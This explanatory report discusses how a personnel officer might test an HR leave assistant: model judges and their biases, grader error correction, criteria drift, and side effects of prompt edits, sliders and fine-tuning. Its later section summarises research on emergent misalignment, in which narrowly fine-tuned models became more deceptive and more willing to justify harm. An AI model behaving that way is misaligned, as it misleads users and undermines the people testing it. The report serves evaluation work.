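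Researchers could test this by planting 24 faults in an AI assistant that handles staff leave. Eight would be visible in a single reply, eight only when someone compares replies, and eight only in the record of the assistant's steps. The researchers would recruit two groups, personnel staff and evaluation specialists who have never worked in personnel, and give everyone the handbook and the same tools. Half of each group would write their own questions. The other half would get 300 ready-made conversations, with records of the assistant's steps, in which every fault occurs at least once.

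Comparing the two halves helps show why testers miss faults. If a personnel officer misses a fault when she writes her own questions but would have caught it in the ready-made conversations, she needs better questions. If she would have missed it in both, she needs help recognising faults in the replies. The researchers should also count false alarms, because a tester could catch every fault just by flagging every reply. Experienced personnel staff should check any reports of faults that nobody planted, since these may be real faults that the researchers didn't think of.

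A study of about 100 people could be enough. If testers' scores on each set of eight faults have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 25 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two groups. The 50 specialists would probably be harder to find than the 50 personnel staff.

If the distinction is right, the personnel staff should do better on the first eight faults and the specialists on the other sixteen. The specialists might match the staff on the first eight by looking everything up in the handbook, which would weaken the case for domain experts, at least where the rules are written down. If the personnel staff did as well as the specialists on all 24 faults once they had the ready-made conversations, then they had mainly lacked conversations to read, which a low-code platform could supply.

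## Whether non-specialists can check an automated grader

The personnel officer finds faults best by reading conversations, but she can't read three hundred of them after every edit to the system prompt. An automated grader will have to assess most of them, so her results will depend on how accurate it is.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge receives a prompt containing the employee's question, the assistant's reply, the criteria and a list of labels to choose from. Software then extracts the verdict from the judge's text. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that IBM built for developing such judges. In this tool, the model first writes an open-ended assessment of the reply, then uses that assessment to pick a label. It also condenses the assessment into the short explanation that the user sees. Writing the reasons first is meant to make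 the model base its verdict on them.

A judge of this kind doesn't look anything up, so unless the prompt includes the leave policy or an expected answer, it can only compare the reply with general information about leave from its training.

Judges can mark one reply at a time (direct assessment) or pick the better of two (pairwise comparison). The officer needs direct assessment to calculate her pass rate. Pairwise comparison would help her choose between two versions of the system prompt, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as versions are added, and ten versions require 45 for every question.

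### Known errors

The order in which options are presented to an automated judge can change its verdict. In a pairwise comparison it may favour whichever reply comes first, and in direct assessment the order of the labels can matter. EvalAssist tests for this by running each judgement twice with the order changed, and flags the result in red if the verdicts differ. The test takes only one extra run per judgement, but it can't catch a judge that gives the same wrong verdict both times.

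Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, even when these are no better. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared a GPT-4 judge with dietitians and clinical psychologists and read the reasons each gave. The judge often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one. The experts wanted simple answers that a patient could follow, and a psychologist worried that too much information might worsen an anxious reader's condition. In the officer's case, such a judge might prefer a reply that repeats the whole absence policy to one that states the employee's sick pay in a sentence.

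Leniency matters most to a tester because it produces false passes. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, studied judges of assistants that use tools, as the officer's assistant would if it filed leave requests. When an employee asked for a week off, it would have to look up his remaining days, file the request and tell his manager, in an order that works. The researchers generated 3,808 office tasks that needed several such steps, each with a known correct sequence, and had five models attempt them. Six judges marked the attempts on the choice of tools, the details supplied to each tool, the order of the steps, and whether they covered the whole request. They marked once with the correct sequence and once without it, which is the usual situation for an assistant already in use.

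A conventional program also scored every attempt against the correct sequence, and the researchers measured how close each judge's marks came to the program's, a measure they call alignment. Judges could give half marks and got partial credit for being close, so alignment is not the share of verdicts that were right. According to the researchers, a judge whose marks were unrelated to the work would average 50%. The program checked only whether the assistant had filled in the right fields, not what it had put in them, so a leave request for the wrong week would have counted as correct.

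Without the correct sequence, alignment was 85–96% on clearly worded requests and 69–85% on vague ones. (The paper's summary gives 77–82% for vague requests, but its full results vary more.) On vague requests, the six judges were within about four points of each other for any given model's work, so a bigger judge helped little.

Some of the leniency came from the standard prompt, which had judges start from full marks when they had no correct sequence to compare with. Changing the starting point to half marks raised alignment on vague requests by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models' work, and by no more than one point for the other three. The officer could easily introduce the same fault by writing "pass the reply unless it is clearly wrong".

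Showing judges the correct sequence raised alignment for some but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently because they marked down workable sequences that differed from the one they had seen. On the harder requests, Gemini did just as badly with the right sequence as with one from an unrelated task. Verma and colleagues call this anchoring. But a judge that closely followed the sequence it was shown should have done much worse with the wrong one, so Gemini may have marked more harshly whenever it had any sequence to compare with.

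Letting a judge reason at length before answering changed alignment by at most 0.3 points. Written criteria for each measure helped more. They raised one judge's alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points, but a second judge gained less and did slightly worse on vague requests. None of the judges is among the newest models, and newer ones may do better.

A second AI judge is also a poor check on the first. When the judges did not have the correct sequence, pairs of them gave identical marks 93% of the time, but Verma and colleagues attribute this mostly to the prompt pushing all the judges towards the same marks. On vague requests, a panel of all six judges did no better than the best single judge.

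The evidence that judges favour models from their own family is mixed. GPT-5.4 seemed to favour its own work on one of the four measures, the order of steps, though the researchers say they can't confirm it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, and none met the study's criterion for favouring its own family. The study compared only two versions of the coach, each built on a different model, so it could have missed a small preference.

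### How false passes hide in a pass rate

Suppose the officer's assistant gives 100 replies, of which 20 are bad. Her grader catches 70% of the bad replies and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones.

| | Grader fails it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Good replies | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The grader failed 18% of the replies, which is close to the true failure rate of 20%. But it wrongly passed 6 of the 20 bad replies. The two rates are close only because it also wrongly failed 4 good replies, which offset most of the 6 it missed.

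Two numbers describe a grader like this. Its sensitivity is the share of bad replies that it fails, here 70%. Its specificity is the share of good replies that it passes, here 95%. The reported failure rate is the bad replies it catches plus the good replies it wrongly fails:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

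true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the officer, that is (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65, or 20%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader is no better than random guessing, and the formula can't be used because it would divide by zero.

Without the correction, changes look smaller than they are. If the officer's edits cut the true failure rate from 20% to 5%, the rate reported by the same grader would fall from 18% to about 8%. If an edit doubled the true rate to 40%, the reported rate would rise to 31%.

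The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity used in it. If the officer has found 20 bad replies by hand and the grader caught 14 of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Even if she knew the specificity exactly, the true failure rate could then be from 16% to 32%. If she had found 100 bad replies and the grader had caught 70, the range for the failure rate would be about 18% to 24%.

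The numbers also change as she improves the assistant. Suppose she fixes all 14 failures that the grader caught and breaks nothing else. The grader misses all six remaining bad replies, so its sensitivity is now zero. It will fail about 5% of replies, all of them good, and the formula with the old numbers will put the true failure rate slightly below zero. This would happen whenever a grader reliably catches one kind of fault, such as rudeness, and reliably misses another, such as the wrong office's rules. She would have to measure the grader again on the kinds of fault that are left.

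### Microsoft's figure of 98%

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be even more misleading. The grader in the table is 90% accurate but misses three in ten bad replies.

Microsoft's figure of over 98% accuracy for clearly written custom graders comes from 540 conversations, with three assistants and ten graders. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the replies were bad, so the figure could describe a grader that catches nearly all bad replies or one that catches none. If 10 of the 540 replies were bad, a grader that passed everything would be right 530 times, or 98.1%. If half were bad, a grader with over 98% accuracy would have caught at least 260 of the 270.

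Microsoft also doesn't say who decided which verdicts were correct, or how accurate each grader was. If nine graders were perfect and the tenth was right only 82% of the time, their average would still be above 98%. The condition about clear instructions is also hard for the officer to apply, since even Microsoft's sample grader for a personnel assistant omits one of its failing labels from the order of severity. The figure is some evidence that custom graders can work well when Microsoft's own staff test them. To judge how many bad replies a grader would miss, the officer would need to know how many bad replies there were and how many were caught.

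### How standards change during grading

To measure a grader's sensitivity, the officer has to mark some replies herself, and marking them may change her idea of a good reply. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this change "criteria drift" after watching nine people use EvalGen, a tool for building graders. All nine were specialists with experience of coding and of building products on language models, including software engineers, machine-learning scientists and consultants.

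EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several possible graders for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks replies as good or bad, and EvalGen then picks the graders whose verdicts best match those marks. The participants checked a model that picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and wrote a sentence about each name.

Two participants began by failing any reply that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more replies, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of. One participant twice failed a reply just to be consistent with earlier marks.

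People also meant different things by the same criterion. All of them had a rule against hashtags. If a tweet said "#Nike", one person wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to keep the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same grader, which checked for the symbol, so it matched the second person's marks but not the first's. More marking couldn't have fixed this, because none of the graders EvalGen had written for the rule tested for what the first person wanted.

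The officer might start by failing every reply that doesn't name a section of the handbook, then decide that "Yes, we're closed on Good Friday" doesn't need one. The new standard is probably better, but her earlier marks now make a correct grader look wrong, so she has to change them. She also can't compare this month's pass rate with last month's until she has graded both by the same rule. Drift can also lower a standard, because someone who sees the same small fault forty times may stop counting it as a fault.

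Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover what their students get wrong. They doubt that more time would settle the criteria permanently, because people were fitting them to whatever the model produced.

It is more worrying that the participants, who build these systems for a living, mostly did not check their finished graders for false passes. Eight of the nine looked at the replies that a grader had failed, to see whether the failures were fair. Only one went through the replies row by row and could notice bad replies that the graders had passed.

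They would have had many grading mistakes to find if their graders were like the ones the researchers tested separately. The researchers marked every output from two tasks by hand, then had EvalGen choose graders for each task using 16 of those marks. On summaries of medical calls, the chosen graders caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. The measured failure rate would have been about 18%, when the true rate was 32%. On product descriptions, the graders caught 73% of the bad outputs but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. The measured rate would have been about 56%, when the true rate was 49%. These graders date from 2024, and current models would probably write better ones.

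Two other studies of such tools also recruited technical people. For *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight "domain experts" about a tool called EvaluLLM. These were data scientists and engineers at a large technology company, whose domain was model evaluation. They used a model judge to pick the model that wrote the best news headlines, and had to write the criteria before seeing any headlines. One participant struggled to write them, and another said it was hard to work out, even in one's own mind, what makes a title good.

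EvaluLLM lets users pick the best headline without knowing which model wrote it, then shows how often the judge agreed with them. One participant noticed that the same model's headline always seemed to come first and asked whether the tool ever switched the order. The officer might not think to ask this unless she already knew that order can affect a judge.

A second paper on EvalAssist (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 15 machine-learning practitioners each completed six tasks with the tool. They ran 131 evaluations in all, about one and a half per completed task. To bring the automated judge's verdicts and their own into agreement, they rewrote their criteria, switched to a different judge, or changed their own verdicts.

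People are sometimes right to change their own verdict. In an illustration of the tool, the user expected a summary to pass, and the judge failed it for copying the article's first two paragraphs. Many people would accept that reason. But if the officer changes a verdict to match the judge's, her agreement with it rises by the same amount whether the judge is right or wrong. The film experiments suggest that people give way easily, even when they shouldn't. She could avoid this by recording her marks before she sees any of the judge's verdicts and changing one only when the handbook shows that she made a mistake.

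More than 700 people at IBM have used EvalAssist. Ashktorab and colleagues report that some of the criteria users wrote fitted only one example, while others were so vague that they left the meaning of key terms to the automated judge.

### How closely judges agree with experts

The officer's own marks are a good check on the grader as long as she knows the answers. If colleagues start asking the assistant about stress or pension tax, she may not know them, and her agreement with the grader will be much weaker evidence that it is right.

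A 2024 study compared a GPT-4 judge with ten dietitians and ten psychologists. The experts in each field read 25 pairs of AI-written answers and chose the better one in each pair. The judge agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while random choice would give about 50%. The dietitians and psychologists agreed with others in their own field 75% and 72% of the time, respectively, so even a very good judge couldn't have scored much higher than that. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, equivalent to one question out of 25.

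Lay users agreed with the same judge 80% of the time, so a layperson checking it would have rated it more highly than the experts did. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that these models reflect lay preferences because companies train them largely on those preferences. They also found that the judge often failed to flag harmful advice. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms.

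All the models in that study are now long out of date. Results for newer judges are better, but they come from different tasks. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* tests judges of AI answers about the news, using a check in two steps:

1. Two experts mark the same answers separately, following written standards. The researchers calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and they aim for at least 0.67. If the experts fall short, the standards need rewriting.
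2. The judge marks answers that nobody used in building it, and the researchers compare its verdicts with the experts' agreed ones. They aim for an F1 score above 0.70.

F1 combines the share of bad answers that the judge catches with the share of flagged answers that are bad. It is high only when both are fairly high.

| What they marked | Experts with each other (alpha) | Judge with experts (F1) |
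|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The first step matters because a judge can't be right about something the experts disagree on. Political lean narrowly missed the first target, so its 0.79 partly measures how well the judge matches the senior expert who settled the disagreements. The judge did much better on single sources than on whole answers, where its scores for overall sourcing had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

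Expert standards seemed to help a great deal. The judge with expert standards scored 0.79 for agreement with the experts about which sources were bad, on a scale where 0 is chance. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own standards scored 0.03 and 0.30. But the agents had only a minimal description of the task and one round of revision, so the comparison doesn't show that a careful person with a good prompt would have done as badly. Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, which builds judges of this kind.

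A grader can meet an F1 target of 0.70 and still miss many bad replies. In the worked example, the officer's grader flagged 18 replies, including 14 of the 20 bad ones. Its F1 is 0.74, so it would meet the target even though it missed the other 6. A grader that never failed a good reply could miss 46% of the bad ones and still reach 0.70.

The way researchers average F1 can also hide a grader's failure to catch bad replies. They can calculate F1 separately for bad and good replies, then weight each score by that group's share of the total. If 20% of replies are bad, a grader that passes everything scores 0 on the bad ones and 0.89 on the good ones, but its weighted average is 0.71, which clears the target. The table's F1 figures are weighted averages of this kind. The weighting hides little in this case, because the paper's averages that count every category equally are also all above 0.70.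 The officer should ask for the F1 score on bad replies alone.

### Which checks the officer could do alone

No study here has given these tools to people like the officer, so there is no direct evidence of how well she would do. Some of the checks are much harder than others.

| Check | How the officer could do it | Help she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grader ever fail anything? | Give it ten replies she knows are wrong | None |
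| Does it miss bad replies? | Read some replies that it passed | None, if she knows the subject |
| Does order matter? | Copy the grader, list the labels in reverse and compare | None, once somebody has told her to try it |
| Does length matter? | Add two paragraphs of handbook text to wrong replies and see if they now pass | None, once somebody has told her to try it |
| Would another expert agree with her? | Have a colleague mark the same replies separately | The colleague, and perhaps someone to calculate alpha |
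| What is the true failure rate? | Put sensitivity and specificity into a spreadsheet | A specialist, to say how uncertain the answer is |
| Does the grader favour its own model family? | Compare judges from several companies on several models' replies | A specialist |

Reading passed replies is the most useful of these. If the officer read a random 20 of the 82 passed replies in the worked example, she would have a more than 80% chance of finding at least one false pass. Reading them might take her half an hour.

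Measuring sensitivity takes much longer because bad replies are scarce. If 5% of replies are bad, she would have to read about 400 to collect 20. It is quicker to damage good replies on purpose, as Microsoft's data scientists do. She could put head office's figures into replies for the smaller office, or delete the notice period. This would test whether her grader catches faults she has already thought of, but the assistant's real mistakes may be harder to spot.

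If the officer and the colleague each passed 95% of replies at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. High agreement on a set of mostly good replies is therefore weak evidence that they apply the same standard. The officer would learn more from discussing each reply that only one of them failed.

DeShong and colleagues suggest saving experts' time by first looking for problems that anyone can spot, such as missing scores, a judge that gives everything the same mark, or replies that were cut off. Experts then check only the judges that pass these checks, by marking the replies without seeing the judges' scores. The researchers haven't yet done the expert marking, and they warn that judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. A low-code platform could run the early checks automatically and leave only the marking to the officer. She would need to repeat the marking whenever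 the platform's owner changed the model behind the grader.

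## Whether changes made without specialists have hidden side effects

With a reliable grader, the personnel officer could check whether an edit fixed what she wanted to fix, but she also needs to know what else it changed. Her repair to the parental leave answers was only one plain sentence, yet it broke the answer about the Christmas closure. Non-specialists can now make other changes that alter the model at a deeper level and leave them less text to inspect.

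| Change | What it alters | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | Text that the model reads before every conversation | Her own instructions, but not how they will affect a given reply |
| Adding examples or documents | More text for the model to read, for some or all questions | The examples and files and, on some platforms, which documents a reply drew on |
| Moving a style slider | The model's calculations while it writes | The slider's label and position, and the new text |
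| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters, and so potentially every later reply | The training examples and whatever replies she tries |

A non-specialist can undo the lighter changes by restoring the old text or moving the slider back, if she recorded what was there before.

### Editing the system prompt

The model generates each word of a reply from all the text it is given, including the system prompt, any handbook passages and the conversation so far. A new instruction can therefore affect replies on subjects it doesn't mention.

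The AI may also be following instructions the officer didn't write. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack", in which the company that makes the model sets rules that nobody else can override, the business that deploys it adds more, and users can add their own preferences. The people who write one layer often can't see the others. If the officer's line about sick pay has no effect, it may conflict with a rule she has never seen.

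Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve. Some researchers report that longer, more specific prompts work best, while others get better results from short ones. Many treat giving the model a role, such as "you are an HR adviser", as a basic technique, but others find that roles barely change the content of replies. Researchers also report that models follow rules less reliably when given a lot of text, and that output can become less stable when an author adds guidelines or changes their order. The officer repairs her assistant mainly by adding lines, so each repair could weaken an earlier one.

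Neumann and colleagues warn that regulators may get a "false sense of control" if they take the text of a system prompt as evidence of how a system behaves. The officer's director could make the same mistake after reading "never give legal advice" in her prompt.

The review collects claims without testing them. Some of the contradictions presumably arose because the papers used different models and tasks. The review is good evidence that people can't reliably predict an instruction's effect by reading it, but it doesn't show that instructions don't work.

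Some changes to a model's instructions clearly work. Language models that repair faulty code often rewrite more of it than necessary. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), explicitly telling three models to preserve the rest of the code reduced unnecessary changes by 19% to 32%, and the models also produced more correct repairs. Three other wordings, tested on one model, all helped too. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models greatly reduced odd habits the models had picked up in training, but didn't eliminate them.

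Those results concern the behaviour the instructions were meant to change. There is less evidence about side effects, but it gives some reason for caution. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compared successive versions of prompts and found that adding reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" was associated with lower scores on maths problems. The drop was much larger on one set of problems than on another. The researchers didn't add the reminders at random, so something else about those edits may have caused the drop.

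A side effect can also leave the score unchanged. According to *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), a prompt can change which evidence a model selects for a claim without improving its final verdict. After an edit, the officer's assistant might start taking the notice period for parental leave from the general absence policy, and her grader would still pass the reply because that policy happens to give the same number of weeks.

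### Adding examples and documents

Suppose the officer wants shorter answers and pastes three good ones into the system prompt. A language model tends to continue whatever pattern its examples share, including patterns their author didn't notice. If all three examples are about full-time staff at head office, the assistant may give shorter answers but also start answering as if everyone works full time. She can spot this risk by reading the examples only if she notices what else they have in common.

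Uploading a document has a different effect: it can change which passages the model reads. An assistant of this kind searches its documents for a few passages that seem relevant to the question and gives those to the model. Passages from a new file may be selected instead of passages from the old ones. If the officer uploads a draft of next year's policy so that the assistant can answer questions about a new type of leave, the search may also pick the draft's paragraph on sick pay. Answers about sick pay can then be wrong, even though she hasn't edited anything on that subject.

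This side effect is fairly easy to trace, because Copilot Studio shows which documents a test reply used. But to see them, she has to open the results for the sick pay questions, and she probably won't if those tests still pass. Whenever she adds a file, she should check the sources for a few questions on every other subject the file covers.

### Sliders that steer style

People often find it hard to say in words how much of a change they want. A participant in one experiment wanted to halve a text, asked a chatbot for a shorter version, and got one a fifth of the original length. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, present Malleable Prompting, a tool that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. If the officer writes "a friendly reminder in three paragraphs about booking summer leave", "friendly" can become a slider and "three" a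 counter.

To apply the slider, the software calculates how likely each possible next word is with "friendly" in the prompt and without it. It then multiplies the difference by the slider's value, λ:

score of a word = log p(without "friendly") + λ × [log p(with "friendly") − log p(without "friendly")]

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has its ordinary effect. The slider goes up to 3. If "friendly" normally makes the word "hi" twice as likely, a setting of 3 makes it eight times as likely, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

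Twelve daily users of AI writing tools tried to reproduce target texts with a new tool that has sliders and other controls, and with an ordinary chat window. Each target had four required features, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. Raters who didn't know which tool had produced a text found that texts made with the new tool had 3.61 of the four features on average, and those made with chat had 3.31. The participants rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with the new tool and 4.08 with chat.

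People's sense of control rose by about a third of the scale, while their measured success rose by less than a tenth. This comparison slightly understates the tool's benefit, because chat users already met most of the targets and the controls closed over 40% of the remaining gap. People may also reasonably feel more in control when a change takes less effort or is easier to reverse. But their ratings are a poor guide to how much more accurate their texts became.

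Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, go further and let the software decide which sliders to offer. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes 30 replies to the same prompt, and the software records its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes.
2. The software finds up to three directions in which these numbers vary most from reply to reply.
3. A second language model reads replies from both ends of each direction and gives it a short label, such as "Formality" or "Urgency".
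4. When the user moves a slider, the software pushes the model's activations in that direction while it writes a new draft.

Each slider's label is a second model's guess at what the slider does. The 16 participants, who all had some experience with prompts, mostly thought the labels were accurate. They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. Thirteen used a view that marks every difference between the old and new drafts.

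Sliders saved time and effort. Tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 with chat, and the median effort rating fell from 6 with chat to 2 with sliders. Fifteen of the 16 participants said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. But only nine felt more in control with the sliders, while seven felt more in control with chat. The researchers had told participants to rely on the sliders in that part of the study, which may explain why their sense of control increased much less than in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Participants rated their own success about equally with both tools, and no independent rater judged the texts.

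Neither user study measured whether the sliders changed facts, the side effect that matters most to the officer. A slider for warmth could turn "you may request up to five days" into "you can take up to five days", which is friendlier but promises something the policy doesn't. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that qualities such as "funny" and "professional" can't be fully separated, and there is no obvious reason to expect that warmth can be fully separated from what a sentence permits.

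### Whether seeing inside the model helps

Showing people what happens inside a model can also make changes less mysterious. A language model processes text in a series of layers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that shows which word the model is closest to producing at each layer. Users can also drag parts of the model's internal state from one sentence into another. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome", but it predicts "Paris" if the user drags in the right piece of its internal state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The change lasts for only one run, so people can use PatchLens to learn about models but not to repair an assistant.

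Sixty-one people with no formal background in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool, and then answered 13 questions about how language models produce text. The PatchLens group got 7.44 right on average, and the Transformer Explainer group got 8.66. PatchLens may have taught people less, but the groups were small, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 fewer right answers for PatchLens to 0.3 more.

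The PatchLens group nevertheless rated their understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. They also found the session less demanding and experimented far more. Of the 32 people in the group, 21 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 who used the other tool. One of the widest gaps between the PatchLens group's confidence and their scores was on the difference between a confident model and a correct one, which a tester needs to understand.

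In both groups, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, so the self-ratings had some value. Lincroft and colleagues didn't test anyone beforehand, so we can't tell from the study how much either group learned. They also didn't ask people in the quiz to predict what a change to a model would do. A better test for the officer's purposes would be to show people an edited prompt and have them predict which of twenty replies will change.

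### Fine-tuning through a web form

To fine-tune a model, the officer would upload a file of questions about leave with good answers, choose a model and start the job. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like hers more likely. The model uses the same parameters for every other topic, so training it on leave questions can also change how it responds to a request for a colleague's medical details.

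*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several papers in which harmless training examples weakened a model's safety behaviour, including Qi and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). A platform can screen uploaded files for openly harmful material, but these examples pass the filter because they contain none. The officer's file might contain 300 polite, correct answers and no refusals.

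Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave well outside that task, an effect now called emergent misalignment. Such experiments show that a small training file can have wide effects, but they usually use deliberately flawed material, such as insecure code, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of training on the officer's correct answers about leave.

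Researchers who followed this up in 2026 disagree about how reliable the effect is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce it in 12 openly available models. Only two, both among the largest, misbehaved consistently across repeated training runs. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training did cause misbehaviour, but the result depended heavily on minor features of the data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to correct the model almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the examples that had caused the misbehaviour. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push a model into misbehaviour and back repeatedly.

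Broad misbehaviour may be uncommon, but if it depends on something as trivial as the length of the answers, the officer can't rule it out by reading her training file.

The kind of damage also varies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured several behaviours separately and found that fine-tuning increased deception fairly consistently across models, while its other effects varied a good deal. Every model became less coherent, and some became less capable. A single misalignment score reasonably indicated how much a model had changed but could hide which behaviours had changed. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so they don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

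A standard test can miss such changes completely. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers directly altered facts stored in a model's parameters, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model's scores on a set of yes-or-no questions about its character hardly changed. But software that compared written replies from the original and altered models found that the altered one often digressed into the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union and was more willing to justify harm or deception. Altering stored facts differs from fine-tuning, but any change could be checked the same way, by giving both versions open questions on subjects the change wasn't about and comparing their replies.

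Repairs may be incomplete too. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives one example from a model that describes pictures. After narrow training, the model invented a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and a model judge scored the reply 95 for misalignment. After further training on harmless examples, it gave a judgmental, stereotyped description that scored 55. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three safeguards used in commercial models. The safeguards reduced the misbehaviour, but some of it still appeared in particular contexts, including harmless prompts. A tester whose questions didn't supply the right context would miss it.

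OpenAI is closing its web form for fine-tuning, and its *Deprecations* page lists 6 January 2027 as the end of new self-serve fine-tuning jobs. Until then, only existing active customers can start them, according to a company email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. A customer who had repaired and tested a fine-tuned assistant would then have to move to another model and repeat the tests.

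### An edit that fixes eight answers and breaks five

For lighter changes, the officer's main protection is the regression test. Suppose the company rewrites its handbook, and only 30 of her 40 questions now pass. She adds several lines to the system prompt and runs the set again, and 33 pass.

| | Passes after the edit | Fails after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 25 | 5 | 30 |
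| Failed before | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 33 | 7 | 40 |

The edit fixed eight answers and broke five, raising the pass rate from 75% to 82.5%. Fixing three answers and breaking none would have given the same pass rate, but this edit broke a sixth of the answers that used to pass. If the eight repairs are about booking a day off and the five breakages are about sick pay, the assistant is probably worse than before.

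Even as a count, eight against five is weak evidence of improvement. The 27 questions whose results stayed the same don't help to decide between the versions. That leaves 13. If the edit made no overall difference, each of those would be as likely to have got worse as better, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5, in either direction, is:

2 × (1,287 + 715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 ≈ 0.58

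The numbers in brackets are the ways of getting 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 heads in 13 tosses, and 8,192 is the number of possible sequences. If 13 results change and the edit is useless, the split will be at least as uneven as 8 to 5 more than half the time. If she had fixed eight and broken only one, that probability would have been 0.04. With five broken, she would need 15 repairs to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only ten questions were failing before the edit.

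A bigger test set would help, but she would need about 450 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, assuming the edit really fixes 20% of questions and breaks 12.5%, as it did here. That is far more than a Copilot Studio test set can hold.

Each of the five breakages could be real damage or ordinary variation between runs. To find out which, she should rerun just those five questions, not 450, several times with both the old prompt and the new one. If a question passes all five reruns with the old prompt and fails all five with the new one, the edit almost certainly broke it, regardless of the totals. She can then remove the new lines one at a time to find the cause.

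This only works if the officer kept the old prompt. Neumann and colleagues recommend saving each version with the reason for the change, and setting clear thresholds that a prompt must meet before release. The officer's threshold shouldn't be a pass rate alone. She could also pick the ten questions where a wrong answer would cost somebody money or expose private information, and refuse to release any version that fails one of them.

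She should also keep her own copy of the questions and results, because OpenAI plans to make existing tests on its Evals platform read-only on 31 October 2026 and to close the platform a month later. Prompts that customers have saved there as reusable objects will stop working the day the platform closes. OpenAI tells customers to move the text into their application's code, which is difficult for anyone who chose the product to avoid code.

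### Which changes she can make alone

The officer can reasonably edit a system prompt by herself if the assistant only answers questions, her test set covers subjects that the edit isn't about, and she reads every reply whose result changed. She will still miss side effects that her questions don't cover or that the grader wrongly passes, but she can restore the old prompt as soon as a colleague complains. The same goes for examples and documents, with the extra check on sources.

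Sliders are safe enough for a draft that she will read before sending. If an assistant answers colleagues directly, she should fix the slider in one position and test that setting as she would a new prompt. If the assistant can also file leave requests or open personnel records, she should check more than its replies after even a change of wording, because the change might alter what the assistant does in those systems.

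Her forty questions about leave aren't enough to test a fine-tuned model, because they can't show whether it has become more willing to deceive people or to help someone forge a doctor's note. She could write a few questions about each, but fine-tuning could also have side effects in subjects she doesn't know. Before anyone at the company uses the model, it needs separate tests of honesty, refusals and general ability, and the original model needs the same tests for comparison.

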